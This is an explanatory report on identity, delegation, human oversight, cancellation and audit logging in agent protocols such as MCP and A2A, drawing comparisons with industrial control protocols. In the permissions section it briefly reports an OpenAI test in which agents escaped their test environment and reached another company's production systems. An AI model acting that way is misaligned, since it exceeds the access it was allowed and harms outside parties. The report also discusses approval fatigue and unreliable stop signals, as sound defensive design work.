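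*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes that both agents present certificates when they connect, so that the caller's identity does not depend on a bearer token alone. A smaller step is to tie each token to a key that the client holds, so a stolen token is useless without the key. OAuth already has two standard methods for this.

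The main difficulty with signatures is managing the keys, which the industrial operators interviewed by CISA also found hard. Message size matters less. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers take 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common type today, but Budzyn and colleagues expect this to cause trouble mainly on slow links, such as those to drones.

### An identity for the person

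DNP3's user authentication failed because the master held every user's key. NIST describes a similar problem when users give agents their passwords, because the service then can't tell the agent from the user. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

MCP's core authorization rules do not require a token to name the user and the agent separately, and A2A has no standard field for the original user.

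OAuth token exchange, an existing standard, can supply both names. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The agent sends the authorization server its own credential and the user's token.
2. The server issues a new token that names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor.
3. The tool reads both names and can apply separate limits to each.

If an assistant hands work to a booking agent, a second exchange can add another actor:

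```
subject: the user
actor:   the booking agent
         previous actor: the assistant
```

The token exchange standard lets a token list earlier actors, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an Agent Identity Protocol that would work with MCP and A2A, therefore goes too far in objecting that token exchange keeps no record of the original chain. The more serious problem arises between companies, because each has its own authorization server and cannot verify another's tokens unless the two have arranged it beforehand. *AI Identity* concludes that no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain of agents trace authority back to the person who granted it.

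Token exchange also requires an extra request to an authorization server at each step, which is a modest overhead for a chain inside one company.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension solves part of this problem for employers. It relies on the company's identity provider, the service through which employees already log in to their work applications. Descope describes four steps:

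1. An employee logs in to an MCP client through the identity provider.
2. The client asks the provider for access to a particular MCP server.
3. The provider applies the administrator's policy and issues a signed statement about the employee.
4. The server's authorization server checks the statement and issues its own limited token.

The administrator can see and withdraw access in one place. The extension became stable in June 2026, with Okta as the first supported identity provider, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Atlassian, which makes workplace software, described its deployment as a private beta.

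Like DNP3 Secure Authentication, the extension depends on every party adopting it, including the identity provider. The Model Context Protocol group responsible for its adoption acknowledges this. The extension also covers only the connection from the employee's client to the server. If that server calls another company's agent, the statement from step 3 does not automatically go with the request.

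### Permissions for each action

The roles in Modbus Security have no common meaning across manufacturers. MCP's scopes are similarly limited, since each server's developer chooses their names and meanings. MCP does standardise the "step-up" request, in which a client asks for a scope it lacks.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a client that requests a new scope should also request its earlier scopes again, so that it does not lose access it still needs. A token can therefore accumulate permissions during a long job. For example, an assistant that had to write one file may keep write permission while it spends the next hour only reading files.

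A2A has a more basic gap. An agent card can list the scopes each skill requires, but a request has no standard field that names the skill, so the receiving agent has to work it out from the text of the message. A program that enforces permissions at this point therefore has no action name to check, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a project that builds open identity tools for agents. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the skill, action and resource it intends to use.

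The declaration could only reduce what the caller may do, so an attacker would gain nothing by faking one. But an agent that does not support the extension would ignore the declaration and behave as before. This is another insecure fallback, and callers could not rely on the limit until the receiving agents supported the extension.

Some permissions need more detail than a scope name. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can describe these permissions in separate fields. AGNTCY uses it in a sample token that allows an agent to restart one named service as part of one task. No product issues this token yet.

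Payments have a more developed format. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate" that others can check against the purchase. The mandate covers the exact basket and price if the user is present, and otherwise sets conditions in advance, such as a maximum price.

Permissions limit only actions that the system checks. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI test in which agents trying to solve a security benchmark escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached another company's production systems. AGNTCY attributes the outcome to permissions being tied to the agent rather than the task. Narrower permissions would have limited what the agents could do with valid credentials, but would not have fixed the flaw.

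### The narrowing rule

A DNP3 master effectively had the combined permissions of all its users, whichever user it claimed to be acting for. The narrowing rule, one of the principles that Zheng and Zhang tested, prevents this between agents, because what A passes to B must be a subset of what A holds. If each agent acts only with the permissions it receives for the task, the sets can stay the same or shrink along the chain, but never grow:

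`held(user) ⊇ held(assistant) ⊇ held(booking agent)`

Suppose a user is allowed to read a calendar, send mail and pay up to 50 euros. The user asks an assistant to reserve a restaurant table, and the assistant gives the job to a booking agent.

| Party | Read the calendar | Send mail | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes | Up to 50 euros |
| Assistant | Yes | No | Up to 50 euros |
| Booking agent | No | No | Up to 30 euros |

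The assistant receives two of the user's three permissions and passes on one of them with its limit lowered from 50 euros to 30. This obeys the rule because any payment within the 30-euro limit is also within the 50-euro limit.

The booking agent pays a 20-euro deposit, and the payment service accepts it. The agent then tries to read the calendar to find another free evening. The calendar server rejects the request because the assistant never passed on permission to read the calendar. The assistant also could not let the booking agent send mail, because the assistant does not have that permission itself.

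Now suppose the booking agent's request reaches the calendar server with only the assistant's credential. The assistant may read the calendar, so the server returns the user's appointments. The booking agent's limit no longer applies, even though every credential is genuine and every check succeeds. The server's log attributes the request to the assistant. If the user wants to stop the booking agent, the server has to block the assistant too.

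The problem gets worse if the assistant uses one credential for all its customers, because the calendar server then cannot verify whose calendar the request is about. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this case, in which a credential identifies the running software but not the user. The server can authenticate the action but cannot link it to what the user authorized.

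The subset rule does not protect a shared budget. If the assistant gives two booking agents permission to pay up to 50 euros each, both delegations are valid, but the agents could spend 100 euros between them. To enforce a total of 50, the payment service has to recognise that both permissions come from the same grant and keep a running total of their spending. *Bounded Agents* notes that established OAuth mechanisms do not account for what an agent has already done.

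### Tokens that can only lose permissions

Token exchange records who delegated to whom, but it does not by itself reduce permissions at each step. An authorization server could keep permissions from expanding by refusing to issue any scope that the earlier token lacked. This needs no new kind of token, but the agent has to contact the server every time it delegates.

Other designs let the agent narrow a token by itself. A macaroon, a type of token that researchers introduced in 2014, contains a list of conditions and a message authentication code. To add a condition, the holder calculates a new code from the old one:

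`new code = MAC(old code, added condition)`

The assistant gives the booking agent only the new code. The agent cannot recover the old code from it, so it can add conditions but cannot remove the condition "up to 30 euros".

However, a service needs the secret key behind the first code to check a macaroon, and with that key it could also create macaroons. DNP3's shared keys had the same weakness. According to *AIP*, macaroons are suitable for simple cases where every service that checks them is trusted. Biscuit, a newer design, uses public keys, so a service can check a token without being able to create one.

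*AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes a chain of signatures, in which each agent signs a token for the permissions it passes on. The receiving software checks each token, from last to first, to confirm that the signature is valid, the permissions narrowed and nobody has revoked them. It treats a request for wider permissions as malformed, so no policy setting can approve it. The owner can also limit how many times agents may delegate.

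Each delegation adds a signature and more checks, so overhead grows with the length of the chain. The last tool must also support the format. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the building blocks as mature but leaves open whether they can work together to control untrusted agents.

### Prompt revocation

Owners need a quick way to withdraw old credentials, as the case of the former contractor in Australia showed. MCP sets no maximum lifetime for access tokens, and the working draft of A2A leaves it to others to define how to revoke a permission that an agent obtains during a task.

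Zheng and Zhang want protocols to revoke an agent's credentials whenever its session closes. MCP no longer has sessions, so expiry or an explicit request would have to trigger the revocation there.

Expiry is the simplest way to end an agent's access. If the user dismisses the booking agent at 3:00, a token that lasts an hour may work until 4:00. A five-minute token stops working by 3:05, but an agent that needs continuous access has to renew it 12 times an hour. Enterprise-Managed Authorization can have the same delay, because a token that the server's authorization server has already issued may keep working until it expires, even after an administrator withdraws the employee's access.

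Access can be revoked immediately only if the service checks an up-to-date register at each request. Budzyn and colleagues make this point about certificates, and *AGENTCAP* requires such a check for every link in the chain. The register then becomes another system that must be available whenever an agent works.

When an agent serves several people, such as a booking agent shared by colleagues, it should keep working for the others after one user dismisses it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that revokes a single link between two parties. The shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid chain of permissions leads to it.

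### Refusal when a check fails

Modbus Security lets a controller accept a client whose certificate has no role. MCP is stricter for servers that use authorization, which must reject invalid or expired tokens. An MCP server without authorization does not check tokens.

A2A's working draft contains two useful rules. When an agent pauses a task to ask for authorization, nobody may treat the pause as permission. A credential the agent then receives does not cover later messages in the same task unless the software, the issuer or an extension provides for it.

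If an interface refuses requests it can't check, legitimate agents have to stop when the authorization server is down. Operators of industrial equipment feared that an expired certificate would block a safety message. For the same reason, an agent that controls equipment needs a safe local fallback. When an agent is booking a restaurant, a delay is usually better than an unauthorized payment.

### Which features can wait

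| Feature | Who would have to change to add it later | When to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | The caller and the receiver | Now |
| Person's identity | The caller, every agent in between and the receiver | Now |
| Permissions for each action | Mainly the receiver, if requests already name the action | Finer scopes can wait, but A2A needs a standard way to name the action now |
| Narrowing | Everyone in the chain | Now, at least as a rule for authorization servers |
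| Prompt revocation | Mainly the authorization server, if clients can renew tokens | Immediate revocation can wait if tokens expire quickly |
| Refusal by default | The receiver, after every legitimate caller has changed | Now |

Finer permissions can come later in MCP because a tool call already names the tool. A server's owner can later split one broad scope into several, and existing clients can respond with a step-up request. The owner can also shorten token lifetimes without waiting for client updates, if clients already know how to renew tokens.

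The first version should refuse anonymous callers by default. The longer servers accept them, the more clients would lose access when the rule changes.

The case for including narrowing now is less certain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the agreement on narrowing as an intuition shared by a few early sources. Designers who fix a detailed token format too soon could repeat the mistake of DNP3's user authentication. It would be safer to start by requiring tokens to name the user and the acting agent, and forbidding authorization servers from widening a permission during an exchange. Token exchange can already support both requirements, and designers could add chains of signatures later.

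### Standards in progress

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for advice on how to tie an agent's identity to a person's, how to handle delegation, and how to grant only the necessary permissions when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. The request drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments.

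The project will initially cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. This excludes the typical A2A case, in which one company's agent delegates work to another company's agent.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OAuth-based login standard OpenID Connect, published a whitepaper on AI agent identity in October 2025 (OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025)). In its response to NIST the following March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what users expect of agents and what developers have implemented.

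The IETF's OAuth working group is drafting a method for clients to identify themselves with a web address, which MCP already recommends. Another of the group's drafts, Transaction Tokens, would carry details of the original request through a chain of services inside one organisation. A separate draft covers sharing authorization information between organisations.

### Complexity for small developers

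A developer who shares a small tool may have no security team, and compulsory OAuth could discourage the developer or lead to a badly built login. The flaws Zhou and colleagues found in OAuth servers support this worry.

Shared software can handle much of the work. *AIP* concedes that OAuth remains the better choice within a single organisation because it is mature and has widely available libraries. An SDK could reject anonymous callers by default and require developers to mark public tools explicitly, which would take one line of code for a weather service. MCP could also continue to exempt servers that run on the user's own machine. Shared software helps less with long delegation chains, because developers have no comparable ready-made software for them. NIST observes that the secure way to use consumer agents must also be easy, or people will keep sharing their passwords.

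### Tracking of users

If the calendar server, the payment service and the restaurant all receive the same identifier for a user, they can combine their records. An authorization server can prevent this by giving each service a different identifier, which OpenID Connect already supports. An investigator with a good reason could still ask the authorization server to link the identifiers.

However, the authorization server itself may collect a great deal of information. In IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an internet-draft, each agent sends all its token requests to one server, which also stores the link between the agent and its legal owner. That server could compile a nearly complete list of the services the agent uses. Budzyn and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that a task meets a condition without revealing the data behind it. These proofs would hide details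 from the receiving agent, but the authorization server could still record which tokens the agent requests. Designers would still need to set strict limits on how long the server keeps its records.

### Control by large identity providers

Enterprise-Managed Authorization requires an identity provider to approve every connection between employees' clients and MCP servers. An outage at the provider could stop all of a company's agents, and a small client might have trouble getting onto administrators' approved lists.

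A company's identity provider already has most of this control, because employees use it for their other applications. The company can also run its own provider with open-source software such as Keycloak. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension is optional, and it describes individual user consent as the ideal model for consumers. Client identities based on web addresses need only a domain, and AGNTCY also accepts identities that an organisation issues for itself.

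Open formats do not guarantee open access, though. A protocol can require authorization servers to support identities from any issuer, but each server's owner still decides which domains and issuers to accept, and a cautious owner may accept only a few large ones.

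## Which means of human oversight must the protocol carry?

Even when an agent has permission to act, human oversight lets a person check the action before it happens or stop it after it has started. Industrial sites could do both long before their protocols had authentication, mostly with switches and wiring outside those protocols. MCP and A2A have messages for pausing work to ask a question and for stopping it, but neither protocol guarantees that a person sees the question or that the work stops.

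### Select-before-operate, switches and interlocks

Engineers call DNP3's two-step command select-before-operate. Opening the inlet valve at the water utility's tank takes three steps:

1. The master sends a message that selects the valve and states the action. Nothing moves yet.
2. The outstation repeats the selection back, and the master compares it with what it sent.
3. The master sends a second message to carry out the action. The outstation obeys only if this message matches the selection and arrives within a time limit, usually a matter of seconds.

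If electrical noise changes the valve's number in the first message, the reply will not match what the master sent, and the master can stop. An impostor can still open the valve by sending both messages, because neither is authenticated. The procedure also does not require a second human decision, since control room software can send both messages after one click.

Two other safeguards work regardless of what arrives over the network. Many machines have a local/remote switch on the panel beside them. A technician who is about to work on the valve turns the switch to "local", which disconnects the controller's remote commands from the motor. The other safeguard is a hard-wired interlock, which works without a person. For example, a float in the tank can open an electrical contact when the water gets too high, so that the motor has no power to open the valve further. Even an intruder who controls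 both the master and the controller cannot change that circuit remotely.

An interlock covers only the dangers its designers foresaw, and it loses its independence if it is part of a networked controller's program. But designers could add one without changing DNP3 or Modbus. Only select-before-operate had to be in the protocol, because both ends had to know what the select and operate messages meant.

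### "Delete 3 files?"

In MCP's July 2026 version, a server can pause a tool call to ask the user something. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of a server that is about to delete three files:

1. The client calls the server's tool.
2. The server deletes nothing yet. It replies that it needs input, and includes the question "Delete 3 files?" and a string that records where it had got to.
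3. The host shows the user the question and collects a yes or no.
4. The client sends the original call again, with the answer and the unchanged string.
5. The server reads both and deletes the files.

The server may ask a question only while it is handling a client's request. Supabase, a database company, told the Model Context Protocol maintainers that it plans to use the feature to confirm the cost of a new project or to confirm a query that would delete data. Such questions were previously difficult for Supabase because its server keeps no record between requests.

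The string in step 2 matters more than it seems to. In the published example it is ordinary text in a common encoding, and anyone can decode it:

`{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`

If the server trusted this string, a dishonest client could get approval for files a, b and c and then replace c with another file. Under the final rules in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a server therefore MUST treat the string as attacker-controlled. If the string affects access or the server's decisions, the server MUST also protect it against changes, for instance with a message authentication code. The server SHOULD include in the protected string the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request.

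These rules protect a confirmation roughly as the matching and the time limit protect a command in select-before-operate, and they also resist deliberate tampering. They do not stop a client from using the same string twice before it expires. Reusing it does little harm if the files are already deleted, but it could make a payment go through twice. A server that must act only once has to enforce that itself.

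The server also cannot verify who answered. According to the Model Context Protocol, the client gathers the information "from the user or other sources", so a program could answer yes to everything. Some clients cannot show questions, and a server must not send them any. The server then has to either refuse the call or act without confirmation, which would be another insecure fallback.

A remote agent in A2A can also pause a task to ask for input. Since A2A has no rules on consent, the client agent may answer by itself even when the remote agent meant the question for a person.

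### Read-only and destructive labels

A host that prompted users to approve every tool call would soon annoy them, so it needs a way to tell harmless calls from risky ones. Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can give each tool four labels, which the protocol's maintainers call hints.

| Label | What it states | Assumed if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
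| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | Yes |

The assumptions are cautious, so an unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. But many servers omit the labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the assumptions.

The protocol does not check these labels. When the maintainers discussed the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

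A client can safely use an untrusted server's tool labels to add checks, but not to remove them. If the server falsely labels a tool as read-only and the client believes it, the client may skip a question that the user needed to see. A false "destructive" label leads at worst to an unnecessary question.

Labels could do more than they do now. In March 2026, the maintainers knew of no client that showed them in its approval prompts. An MCP interest group is considering six independent proposals to change the labels, according to its charter. The maintainers ask whether each proposed label is "a hint or a contract". If safety depends on the label being true, they want the guarantee to come from authorization, network controls or an isolated environment, which are the closest equivalents an agent has to the float in the tank.

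### Stopping a task

A user who notices a mistake will want to stop the agent. The Model Context Protocol has a signal for this, whose form depends on the connection. A client on the user's own machine sends a cancellation message. Over the web, the client closes the connection it was waiting on, and the server MUST treat that as a cancellation. The server SHOULD then stop work, but it may ignore the signal if it cannot cancel the request.

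The rules are looser for long jobs. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an optional extension, requires a server to acknowledge a cancellation but not to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" afterwards and may even finish successfully. The client can delete its own records of the task as soon as it sends the request, in which case the user may never learn how the job ended. Similarly, under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the remote agent will try to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed".

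A protocol cannot guarantee that a cancel request will succeed, because the request may arrive after the work has finished, and a sent email cannot be recalled. But it can require the agent to report truthfully whether it cancelled the task. In the defence company Anduril's *CancelTask*, an agent that cannot cancel must report a refusal and explain why. An operator at the water utility has a similar check, since the tank level on the screen shows whether the valve really closed.

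Software also falls short of the existing rules:

- A user's bug report, *Cursor doesn't send MCP cancellation notifications when user clicks cancel button*, describes how tools kept running after the user clicked "cancel" in Cursor, a code editor.
- In Google's toolkit for building agents, every attempt to cancel a task through A2A failed because nobody had written that function, as ryleymao (2026) explained in January when proposing a repair.
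- The Model Context Protocol documentation for the Ruby SDK describes a case in which the client reports a cancellation while the server runs the request to completion.

### Work that another agent has started

Stopping a task is harder once an agent has passed work on. Suppose the user in the restaurant example presses "stop" just after the assistant gives the job to the booking agent. By then, the booking agent has paid the 20-euro deposit and asked a third agent to watch for an earlier table.

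The assistant cancels its task with the booking agent. If the booking agent complies, it stops its own work, but the deposit stays paid until someone arranges a refund. The third agent keeps watching unless the booking agent cancels the third agent's task too, and nothing in A2A makes this automatic. The assistant cannot cancel that task itself, because A2A lets a client list only the tasks it is entitled to see, and the third agent's client is the booking agent.

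*Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several agent systems, finds that A2A has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so an operator has to list them and cancel each one. The banking standards body BIAN makes the same criticism in its *Agent Governance Protocol*, which it proposes as the solution. A developer with a chain of three agents also raises the problem in *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, asking how a user's click to cancel can reach the last agent.

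*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains why withdrawing an agent's credentials does not fully stop its work. A service may already have accepted a request made with the credentials, and the agent may have set up triggers that fire later. Some of the remaining work may serve another user who still wants it. A complete stop has to account for all of these, so it requires a record of what each agent started.

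The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, also lets each agent decide whether to pass a cancellation on. But it does address the danger that a user's approval arrives after the cancellation. An agent SHOULD ignore such late answers and not use them to resume the work.

### How often people click "approve"

Asking users for approval more often does not necessarily give them more control. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked before every file change and command. Resilient Cyber reports an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, puts the figure at 97%.

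A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness because most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested people on commands it knew to be dangerous. According to the software company Hyrax, the participants blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (14%), while a classifier, a program that judges each command automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Participants blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

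The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. But fatigue cannot explain why the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands at the beginning. They may have been unable to judge the commands from what they saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request was uninformative. A request to run a script, for example, may show the script's name but not what the script will do. Similarly, "Delete 3 files?" does not name the files.

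Anthropic sells the product it tested, so independent tests would be valuable. The classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through. Its block rate should also be read alongside how often it stops harmless commands, because a program that blocked everything would score 100%.

Anthropic introduced the classifier in March 2026 as "auto mode" and made it the default for individual and team plans in August, but Enterprise customers still have to turn it on. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve either one action or similar actions for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do.

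Other products ask the user to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But they may also reject a plan because they would do the job differently, so the higher rate does not show that they notice dangers.

Asking people fewer approval questions helps only if the remaining questions are the important ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests designs that tie each approval to the exact effect of an action. With simulated approvers, the agents completed all 97 harmless tasks and asked an average of 0.75 questions per task. When an attacker flooded the approver with requests, the attack always succeeded if there was no limit on the number of requests, and succeeded in 45% to 60% of cases if there was a limit. Real people might do better or worse than the simulated approvers.

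Users need a way to stop the whole job as well as deny individual requests, because a denial blocks only one action. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* denied several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and could not tell whether it was still keeping within the intended limit.

### Should the application handle oversight?

The case for leaving oversight to the application is strong. Only the host has a screen and a user, and no message can prove that a person read a question before answering it. The right amount of oversight also depends on the job, and good practice is changing quickly, as Anthropic's move to auto mode shows. If MCP had required a person to approve every tool call, Anthropic could not have made that change without breaking the protocol's rules, and users would still be clicking through requests they do not read. Industrial history also supports this side,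 since the switch and the float needed no protocol.

The host often lacks the information to ask the user a good question. Supabase's server has the price of a new project, but the host may have only the name of the tool the model wants to call, "create project". If every server invented its own way to ask the user, hosts would have to support them all, and most would support few. MCP's first version handled authentication this way, leaving servers to invent their own methods.

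The case for including a stop signal in the protocol is even stronger. A host can stop its own agent, but it can control another company's software only through messages that company has agreed to obey. An application can set a limit such as a spending cap without anyone's help, but it cannot by itself recall work from an agent three steps down a chain of delegation.

The two views are therefore compatible if the protocol carries the question, the answer and the stop signal, and the application decides when to use them.

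| Message | What must be common | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A standard way to ask before acting, with the exact action in a form that software can check | The wording, the screen and which actions need a question |
| Answer | Yes, no or no reply, valid only for that action and for a short time | Whether a person, a company policy or a classifier decides |
| Risk label | The meaning of each label and the cautious assumption when it is missing | How far a client trusts a particular server |
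| Stop signal | A duty to pass it on, and a reply that distinguishes "stopped", "too late" and "refused" | How each agent ends its work |

MCP already covers most of the first three rows. It should add a rule that when a server requires confirmation, neither a missing reply nor a client's inability to prompt the user counts as approval. Owners can measure whether their reviewers actually check requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject requests, and planting faulty requests that the system blocks before they can take effect.

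The requirement in the fourth row is the most urgent, and both protocols lack most of it. If one agent does not pass on the stop signal, no agent after it receives the signal, so the signal is dependable only if every agent in the chain supports it. A2A's designers could require that support now, while the chains are still short.

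## What must the protocol record?

An operator can log every message that arrives, but the log identifies people and programs only as reliably as the messages do. MCP and A2A both have ways to link records of the same job. Neither has a standard message field for the person who requested an action or for that person's approval.

### An entry in a Modbus log

Suppose the inlet valve at the water utility's tank opens during the night, and a log of network traffic contains this entry:

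`02:14:07  10.0.5.20  write register 12 = 1`

A log of Modbus traffic might show that a computer at address 10.0.5.20 set the register that opens a valve. If that is the control room's computer, the shift engineer, a trainee or an intruder could have been using it. A more detailed log would not show which of them it was, because Modbus messages don't identify the user.

A shared key would narrow the search to the parties that hold it, but any of them could have produced the entry, as with DNP3's withdrawn user authentication. Attribution needs a signature made with a private key that only one party holds, and blytkerchan adds that this key must outlast the session. A bearer token in a log is also poor evidence, because the service that received it has a copy and could have written the entry.

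A signature proves only that someone used the private key. A thief may have stolen the key, or a malicious email may have misled the agent that holds it.

### A 20-euro deposit

The booking agent in the restaurant example pays a deposit of 20 euros. A complete record of the payment would have eight fields.

| Field | Example | Question it answers | If the field is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | User 4821 | Whose request was this? | Nobody can check whether the agent was entitled to spend this person's money |
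| Agent | Booking agent, acting for the assistant | Which program sent the request? | The owner does not know which agent to stop |
| Tool and version | `pay_deposit`, version 2.3 | Which code handled it? | An investigator may test a newer version that no longer has the fault |
| Arguments | 20 euros to the restaurant | What did the agent ask for? | A wrong amount could be the agent's mistake or the tool's |
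| Approval | Approval 77, for one payment of 20 euros | Who agreed, and to what? | A payment the user approved looks like one the agent made on its own |
| Result | Accepted, payment 9003 | Did the money move? | A refused attempt looks like a completed payment |
| Time | 18:02:11 UTC | When did it happen? | Nobody can check whether the approval was still valid |
| Trace number | `0af7…319c` | Which job was this part of? | Nobody can reliably find the matching records in other logs |

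Suppose the user's bank statement shows two payments of 20 euros. The payment service's log has two entries, four seconds apart, with the same trace number and the same approval number, 77. That approval covered one payment, so the second was a mistake.

A lost connection could have caused the second payment. Under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol, a client that loses the reply to a request must use a new request ID when it tries again. The two payments would then have different request IDs and look unrelated without the trace number. Without the approval number, the investigator could not tell a repeated payment from a second deposit the user had approved.

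The payment service observes the arguments, the result and the time directly, but it relies on other parties to identify the requester and the agent and to supply the approval and the trace number. If the assistant writes "approved" in its request, the log proves only that the assistant claimed to have approval.

### MCP's retired logging feature

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated its built-in logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year. The maintainers thought it added too little for its complexity. They recommended instead a program's ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit for monitoring software, because they considered both mature.

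The loss for auditing is small, because the feature carried diagnostic messages from a server to a client. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) is a failed connection to a database. Several of its rules made it unsuitable for audit records:

- The server could send messages only if the client had asked for them with that request, and even then it could send none.
- The client chose the minimum severity. If it asked only for errors, a successful payment would leave no message.
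- The client could discard the messages.
- Messages were not allowed to contain personal identifying information, so they could not name the requester.

The Model Context Protocol guide to the Python SDK says, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." The security company Bishop Fox reports, much as the NSA did, that most servers log nothing or little more than a tool's name and the time.

In March 2026, the maintainers listed audit trails among the problems that companies were having with MCP (Model Context Protocol (2026)). They expected most of the solutions to be extensions, to avoid making the basic protocol heavier for everyone else. The five priority areas in their next roadmap, about five months later, include agent identity but not audit (Model Context Protocol (2026)). The identity work covers agents that act for an absent user or pass narrower authority to other agents. It could improve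 audit records more than a new log format would, because servers would have an agent identity worth recording.

### What a trace number proves

The July version also standardized the names of three optional fields that link the records of one job: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Some SDKs already used these names. The Model Context Protocol proposal explains that if other developers had chosen different ones, the links between their logs would have broken.

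The Model Context Protocol specification's example of a `traceparent` value is:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two characters give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace number, which stays the same for the whole job. The following 16 identify the step that made this call, so an investigator can reconstruct the order of the calls even if two companies' clocks differ. The last two show whether the caller may have recorded the trace.

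A common trace number lets an investigator match entries in the client's and server's logs, which are normally kept separately. Tyk's *How to audit Model Context Protocol (MCP) server access and activity logs* gives the example of a suspicious database deletion. The server's log shows the deletion, but the user's original request is in the client's log.

A trace number does not prove identity, however. Any client can invent one, or copy one from another job to make its own request look like part of that job. The client's name and version don't prove identity either, because the client reports them itself.

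Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on Kubernetes, proposes putting an identifier for the delegating user in the `baggage` field, which would make logs easier to search. But the field's format does not prove that the identifier is genuine, and every service that receives the field could learn whom the agent is working for. An investigator should rely on the user named in a verified token and treat the `baggage` entry as a hint.

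Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save space. A sample is enough to find a slow service, but an audit of payments needs a record of every payment.

### A2A's position

A2A leaves tracing and monitoring to established business practice. Under A2A's 2025 guidance, clients and servers SHOULD take part in tracing and pass on the trace ID in standard HTTP headers. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* also recommends logging task IDs and auditing important events, such as task creation.

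A task identifier links two companies' records of one task. If the vendor's agent passes some of the work to a third agent, that agent opens a new task with its own identifier. Only a trace number that every agent passes on would link the records of the whole chain. A signed agent card would not link them either, because the signature covers the card and, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out, does not authenticate individual requests.

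Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional Traceability extension in which an agent returns a list of the tools and agents it called. If one of those agents also supports the extension, its list can appear inside the first agent's, so the result can show an entire job in one place. But each agent writes its own list and could leave something out. The list also discloses internal work that A2A otherwise lets companies keep private, so some suppliers will probably refuse to provide it.

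### AgentRFC's audit principle

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang express their principle that every operation must leave an audit record as:

`audit_count ≥ msg_count`

At every point, there must be at least as many audit records as messages. This requirement is enough to identify a protocol that lets agents act without leaving any record.

The count cannot show whether the records are complete or accurate. Suppose an agent reads a calendar, sends an email and pays a deposit. If the log contains three records of the calendar request and none of the email or payment, the rule still holds, because there are as many records as operations. It would also hold if every record named the wrong user. A stronger rule would require a separate record for each operation, with a verified requester and agent, the exact action and its result.

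### Proposals for signed records

Several developers have proposed signed records, usually called receipts. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), an internet-draft, defines a receipt for a decision to allow or refuse an agent's request. The receipt records the decision maker's identity, the tool or resource, the decision and the time. Anyone with the right public key can check it without contacting the issuer. A receipt for permission to pay does not show that the payment succeeded, so an investigator would still need a record of the result.

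Jongerius, in *Every MCP Tool Call My AI Makes Now Gets a Signed Receipt*, describes a program that sits between an MCP client and server and signs a receipt for every tool call. It also links the receipts in a chain, in which each one contains a fingerprint of the one before it. A fingerprint is a short value that changes if anyone alters the original:

`fingerprint 3 = hash(record 3, fingerprint 2)`

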